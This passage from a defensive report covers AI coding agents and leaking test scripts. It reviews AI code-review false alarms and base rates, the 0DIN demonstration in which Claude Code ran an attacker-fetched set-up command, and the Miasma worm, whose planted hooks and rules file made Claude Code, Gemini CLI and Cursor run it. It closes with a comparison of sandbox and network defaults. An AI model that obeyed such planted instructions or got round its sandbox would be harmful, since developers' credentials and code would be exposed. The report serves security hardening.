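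The wording of a review prompt can affect the number of false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined ordinary programming errors and found that models rejected correct programs 5.4 percentage points more often with the fullest review prompt than with a prompt for a direct verdict. Under an earlier study's scoring, the increase was 18.8 points. Many of the programs labeled correct had real defects, so a high false-alarm rate can partly reflect labeling mistakes.

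Text inside the code under review can also mislead an AI reviewer, so its approval should not be the only check.

The best published results on malicious changes come from Datadog, which sells the tool it tested. Lamb and colleagues describe BewAIre, which scans nearly 10,000 pull requests a week and alerts security staff to suspicious ones. An early version raised false alarms on more than 10% of safe changes, which would mean about 1,000 a week. Six months of work on the prompt and the test data reduced the rate to 0.03%, or about three a week.

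The detection rate is less clear. On Datadog's test set, the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of safe changes cleared was just over 93.5%. If the system cleared nearly all the safe changes, it must have caught about 87% of the malicious ones. It caught every malicious change connected with a set of known package attacks, including the theft of the Nx token.

Datadog later split the work into two stages. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates anything suspicious. The second model can open other files, look up the author's history and check whether somebody quietly reversed an earlier change. Doutre and colleagues report that this reduced false alarms on 690 test changes from 17 to none. The overall accuracy of 99.86% implies one error, which must have been a missed malicious change because there were no false alarms. Even if nearly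 all 690 changes were safe, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.4%, or 40 a week at Datadog's volume. The system detected 95.5% of known malicious packages in a separate test.

### Why most alerts can be false

A reviewer with a high detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company checks 10,000 test scripts and 10 of them leak data. Its tool catches 95% of leaking scripts and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. On average, the results would be:

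| Hypothetical scripts | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Safe | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |
| All | 209.3 | 9,790.7 | 10,000 |

The tool raises about 209 alerts, and fewer than 10 are real. In general, if *p* is the share of scripts that leak, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

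In this example, about 4.5% of the flagged scripts (9.5 / 209.3) leak data. The tool is still useful, because people examine only 209 scripts instead of 10,000, and the chance that a script leaks falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000 once the tool clears it. But if each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team will need about 35 hours to find nine or ten leaks. After 20 false alarms in a row, a reviewer may stop looking carefully.

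Catching more leaks would hardly change this, because a tool that caught all 10 would still raise about 200 false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, which Datadog reports for its own system, the tool would raise only about three, and roughly three-quarters of its alerts would be real.

A tool can also look better in a test than in use if the test contains a larger share of malicious code. Ryan and colleagues tested 10 safe packages for every malicious one, but estimated that PyPI has about 73. With the same hypothetical detection and false-alarm rates, 83% of alerts would be real at the first ratio and 39% at the second. Zhao and colleagues found 564 previously unknown malicious projects among 120,000 on GitHub, or about one in 213, and at that rate 18% of alerts would be real. Nobody has published the share of AI-written test scripts that leak data, so a team can't calculate its own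 figure in advance, but it can record how many alerts turn out to be real.

A second check on the flagged scripts removes many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, the 209 alerts would shrink to about 13, nine of them real. Two AI reviewers may make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the results of running the script in isolation or of a person tracing the data. The second check also raises the expected number of missed leaks from 0.5 to about one, which is a reason to block unapproved network access when the tests run.

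## Limiting what a test can read and where it can send it

A reviewer can read every line of a script and still not know what it will do, because the script may fetch some of its instructions when it runs. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*.

### A repository without the malicious command

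Hall and Engelbrecht prepared a project that looked ordinary and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code read the set-up notes and installed the required packages. When it tried to use the program, it got an error message that named a set-up command to run first, and it ran the command, as most developers would. The set-up script then fetched what appeared to be a configuration value from an internet record that the attacker controlled, and ran it as a command.

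The command gave the attacker remote control of the computer with the developer's permissions, including access to any keys stored in environment variables. The developer saw two routine messages about the setup. The attacker could replace the command at any time by editing the outside record, without changing the repository.

The set-up script contained the line that fetched the outside value and executed it. A reviewer who traced data from outside addresses to lines that execute it would have found that line, so Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner or human reviewer would ever catch the attack is too strong. But the reviewer could not have learned from the repository what the fetched command would do, and in the demonstration nobody read the script before the agent ran it. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything that a set-up command will run, including anything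 it downloads.

### Miasma: a worm that started when someone opened a project

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described Miasma, a worm, or malicious program that spreads itself from one system to others. Attackers had put it into 32 of Red Hat's packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. It ran as soon as somebody installed an affected package, searched developers' computers and CI jobs for credentials, and used those credentials to spread to other packages and repositories.

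The next day, the worm also began spreading without any package. According to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos*, the attacker added the malicious program to projects on GitHub, along with settings files that would start it. Claude Code and Gemini CLI would run it at the start of a session, and the editor VS Code would run it when someone opened the folder. A rules file contained an instruction for Cursor's assistant to run it during set-up. Downloading a project was safe as long as no one opened it in one of these tools.

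The attacker also replaced the project's test command with one that started the worm, so a developer or CI job that ran the tests would have launched it even without using an AI tool. The attacker described the change as a dependency update, although it updated no dependencies.

SafeDep found the settings files in 123 repositories, including an official Microsoft one, and considers this a minimum because GitHub's search does not cover everything. One developer's five projects received the same change within 49 seconds, so a program almost certainly made the changes. SafeDep could not confirm how the program got access, but the evidence points to a stolen GitHub token.

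The Hacker News (2026) reported that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after the attack. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* notes that one of them held a component used in other people's CI jobs, and those jobs stopped working. It is unclear how many of the 73 contained the worm. HaystackID notes that the public record does not establish whether the repositories carried the code that runs inside AI tools.

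### Giving the test less to steal

Nearly every test formats text, so stopping a script from packaging data is hard. The practical safeguards instead restrict what the script can read or where it can send data.

The simplest way to limit what a test can read is to give it invented data. If a shop's test database contains only imaginary customers, a leak of its contents harms nobody. But invented records may lack the oddities of real ones, such as missing postcodes or very long names, so developers may be tempted to copy real records when a test fails to reproduce a bug. Invented data also doesn't protect the project's source code or the secrets in the test's environment.

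Most tests can run without secrets, and exposing secrets to unreviewed code is dangerous. Microsoft traced a July 2026 attack on AsyncAPI, an open-source project, to a CI job that built documentation previews. The job ran code from an outsider's pull request while it had access to the project's secrets. The attacker then used AsyncAPI's automated account to change the project's code, and the normal release process published five poisoned package versions. Microsoft's explanation is partly an inference, because the public log does not show the theft of the account's token.

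Someone had already tested the weakness in April, and a proposal to separate outside code from the steps that used secrets had been awaiting review since 17 May.

The AsyncAPI attack also got around a more specific safeguard that Microsoft had recommended in June, which was to stop npm packages from running scripts during installation. This would have blocked the version of Miasma in Red Hat's packages, but the July version ran when another program loaded the package. Removing secrets from a job protects them no matter how the malicious code starts.

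If a test has to log in to a service, a team can give it a credential that works only for a test account and expires quickly. Malicious code can still use the credential while the job is running. Red Hat's release process used short-lived permission to publish instead of a stored password, but attackers took over the process that could request this permission, so their packages carried authentic signatures. A test job should therefore have no way to request permission to publish.

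Another option is to keep the real secret outside the environment where the test runs. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts the commands the agent runs. The command receives a placeholder, and a separate program inserts the real key only into requests to approved services. A script that copied the whole environment would get the placeholder instead of that key. The user has to list each secret to protect, and the feature depends on an experimental setting. A malicious script could still misuse the service the key unlocks.

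### Restricting where the test can send data

Blocking all network access stops a script from contacting an outside server, whatever the script has read. Tests that normally call an outside service can use a simulated one on the same machine. For example, a test of an online shop might send its payment request to a small program that always returns "payment accepted". But the simulation may be wrong or out of date, so the team still needs some tests against the real service. It can run these in a separate job with only the access they need.

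Local restrictions can also interfere with ordinary testing. In Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, a test can reach a simulated service that it starts itself but cannot connect directly to one already running elsewhere on the machine. Most database software cannot connect from inside the sandbox even to an approved address, and the container tool Docker does not work there. Users can exempt such commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the user's full access. Database tests are therefore likely to be exempted, although they may be the ones closest to real customer records.

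Blocking the network also leaves the channels that CI services provide, such as the public logs used in the tj-actions attack.

An approved address list is less strict. The test may contact only the services on the list, which would have stopped the altered Codecov uploader from reaching the attacker's server. The list would probably not have stopped Miasma, because that worm sent stolen credentials to GitHub, which most development teams have to allow. Microsoft found that the worm created a public repository in the victim's account and saved the credentials there. The worm also contained an inactive function for sending data to an Anthropic address that any team using Claude Code would need to approve.

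The lists that companies provide can have the same weakness. The security company PromptArmor warns that OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex, "Common Dependencies", includes services that researchers have shown can be used to send data out. Anthropic likewise warns that approving a site as broad as GitHub can let data leak. Claude Code's filter normally checks the site's name without examining the contents of encrypted connections.

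More specific rules can reduce this risk. GitHub lets administrators approve a single folder on a website instead of the whole site. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the company's cloud service keeps the user's real GitHub credentials outside the agent's machine, limits GitHub requests to repositories attached to the session, and lets the agent upload code only to its current branch. Such rules should make it much harder for a worm to save data in a new public repository.

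### Isolated machines

An isolated machine, such as a temporary virtual computer, keeps a test away from the developer's personal files and saved passwords. Deleting the machine afterwards also removes anything the test installed. But the test can still read whatever is on that machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs without its own restrictions inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials.

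Anthropic argues that isolation has to cover both files and the network. Malicious code can use an open network to send out any key it finds. Even if its own network access is blocked, code with unrestricted access to files can alter other programs on the machine and use them to reach the network.

The isolation also has to cover every program involved. Claude Code's sandbox covers the commands the model runs, but not "hooks", which are commands defined in a settings file that Claude Code runs automatically. Miasma used a hook to start in Claude Code, so it would have run with the user's full access even with the sandbox on. To isolate hooks, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

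Attackers have bypassed isolation before, and GitHub warns that a sophisticated attack may get past its agent's firewall.

### Traffic logs and human approval

A team can use a log of outgoing connections to find a leak that the other safeguards missed and to identify which credentials to replace. Microsoft advised organisations that Miasma might have affected to search their CI logs for unexpected connections. A log does not stop the data from leaving unless a person or an automatic alarm reacts in time. A leak through GitHub may also go unnoticed, because the log may show only that the job contacted GitHub, as most jobs do.

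Even an unfamiliar address can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, the security monitoring company Elastic was investigating suspicious activity by a coding agent's processes when it found a script making encrypted connections to an analytics address. The address alone could not show whether the script was sending data out or fetching it, but Elastic thought it was fetching data, judging by how the script was written.

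Asking a person to approve commands can stop a leak before it happens, but only if the person can see the danger. An approval request to run the project's tests doesn't show where those tests send data. The set-up command in the 0DIN demonstration looked just as routine. A request that names an unfamiliar outside address gives the user more information to judge the risk.

People also stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its sandbox, which lets harmless commands run without approval. Users can also approve a type of command in advance, but if such a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and the earlier approval can cover the retry.

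OpenAI offers an optional AI reviewer that can answer approval requests on the user's behalf. It looks for signs of data theft and other dangers, and blocks the action if the review fails or takes too long. It reviews only actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, so it does not check what a script does within its existing permissions.

GitHub requires a person's approval before CI jobs run on Copilot's changes, and it does not let whoever gave the agent its task approve the resulting pull request, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. A second person therefore has to look at the work, at least in projects that require approval.

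### What Claude Code, Codex and Copilot allow by default

The table compares the default network access of three companies' coding agents, as their documentation described it between June and October 2026.

| Agent | Default network access | Access to files and secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | Not restricted by the sandbox, which is off. Once it is on, no outside address is approved in advance | With the sandbox on, commands can still read most files, including saved keys |
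| Claude Code in the cloud | A list that includes package collections, GitHub and cloud companies' developer tools | Fresh virtual machine, but any command can read the environment variables |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off. Codex asks before running a command that needs it | Commands can normally change files only in the project and temporary folders |
| Codex in the cloud | On during set-up, then off while the agent works | Configured secrets are available during set-up and removed before the agent starts |
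| Copilot's cloud agent | GitHub's own services and a recommended list that includes package collections | The firewall does not cover programs started by the configured set-up steps |

Codex has the strictest defaults, and Claude Code on a user's own computer relies most on permission prompts. The cloud versions of Claude Code and Copilot are in between because their allowlists let an agent download packages but block most other sites.

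An agent without network access cannot install a missing package or look up current documentation, so users who need these may relax the rules more than they intended. On a user's computer, turning on Codex's network access allows connections to any public address unless the user also turns on a separate filter. In the cloud, users can choose a list of approved sites, but OpenAI's *Agent internet access* shows how an ordinary task can leak code. In its example, a bug report describes a failing script. When Codex runs the script to reproduce the error, the script sends the project's latest commit to an outside server.

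The set-up phase of Codex's cloud service is a weak point because it installs packages while it has both network access and the configured secrets. The version of Miasma in Red Hat's packages ran during installation, so a similar package could steal those secrets before the agent began work, and removing them afterwards would not undo the theft. A team can reduce the risk by giving the set-up phase only the secrets it needs to download packages.

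If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, for instance because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. Organisations can require Claude Code to stop instead. A repository's settings file can also loosen some of the sandbox's restrictions, unless an organisation has made the sandbox compulsory. Miasma planted this kind of settings file, but used it to start the worm rather than to weaken the sandbox.

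Copilot's firewall is on by default, but the setting can be changed for each repository. Since April 2026, organisations have been able to enforce the firewall across all their repositories and prevent individual repositories from adding their own approved addresses, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). When the firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer would see evidence of an attempted leak next to the code.

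None of these protections applies when an ordinary CI job later runs a test that the agent wrote. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes lists that control which addresses an agent running inside a CI job can reach. The default allows only basic infrastructure. Teams need similar limits on the ordinary jobs that run their tests.

### Which safeguards would have stopped the price test?

The price-calculator test copied every environment setting into a "diagnostics" report and sent it to diagnostics.example. The table applies each safeguard separately.

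| Safeguard | Effect on the leak |
|---|---|
| Invented test data | None. The price was already invented, and the secrets came from the environment |
| No secrets in the job | The report still leaves, but contains only less sensitive details, such as folder names |
| Short-lived, narrow secrets | The attacker has less time and can reach less |
| No network access | Stops it |
| Approved address list | Stops it, unless the team has approved diagnostics.example |
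| Isolated machine | Protects everything outside the machine, but not secrets placed inside it |
| Log of outgoing traffic | Records the connection but does not stop it |
| Approval of the test command | Probably none, since running a price test looks harmless |
| Approval of each new address | Stops it if the user questions why a price test needs diagnostics.example |

It would be best here to both block the network and remove the secrets. The price test needs neither network access nor secrets, so it would still work. If one restriction failed, the other would still prevent a password from being leaked.

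By default, Claude Code runs on a user's computer with its sandbox off, so it would have sent the report once the user allowed the test to run. Codex would have blocked the connection during its own work. The cloud versions of Claude Code and Copilot would also have blocked it, because diagnostics.example is not on their standard lists of allowed domains.

A blocked leak could still go unnoticed, because the test ignores sending errors and would pass. The developer might then merge the test, and the leak would succeed the first time somebody ran it on a machine with secrets and an open network. Copilot's warning would give the reviewer a reason to remove the code before that happened. With the other agents, somebody would have to check a record of blocked connections. Anthropic's cloud service logs the names of the sites a session requests, while Codex's optional activity logging is off by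 default.
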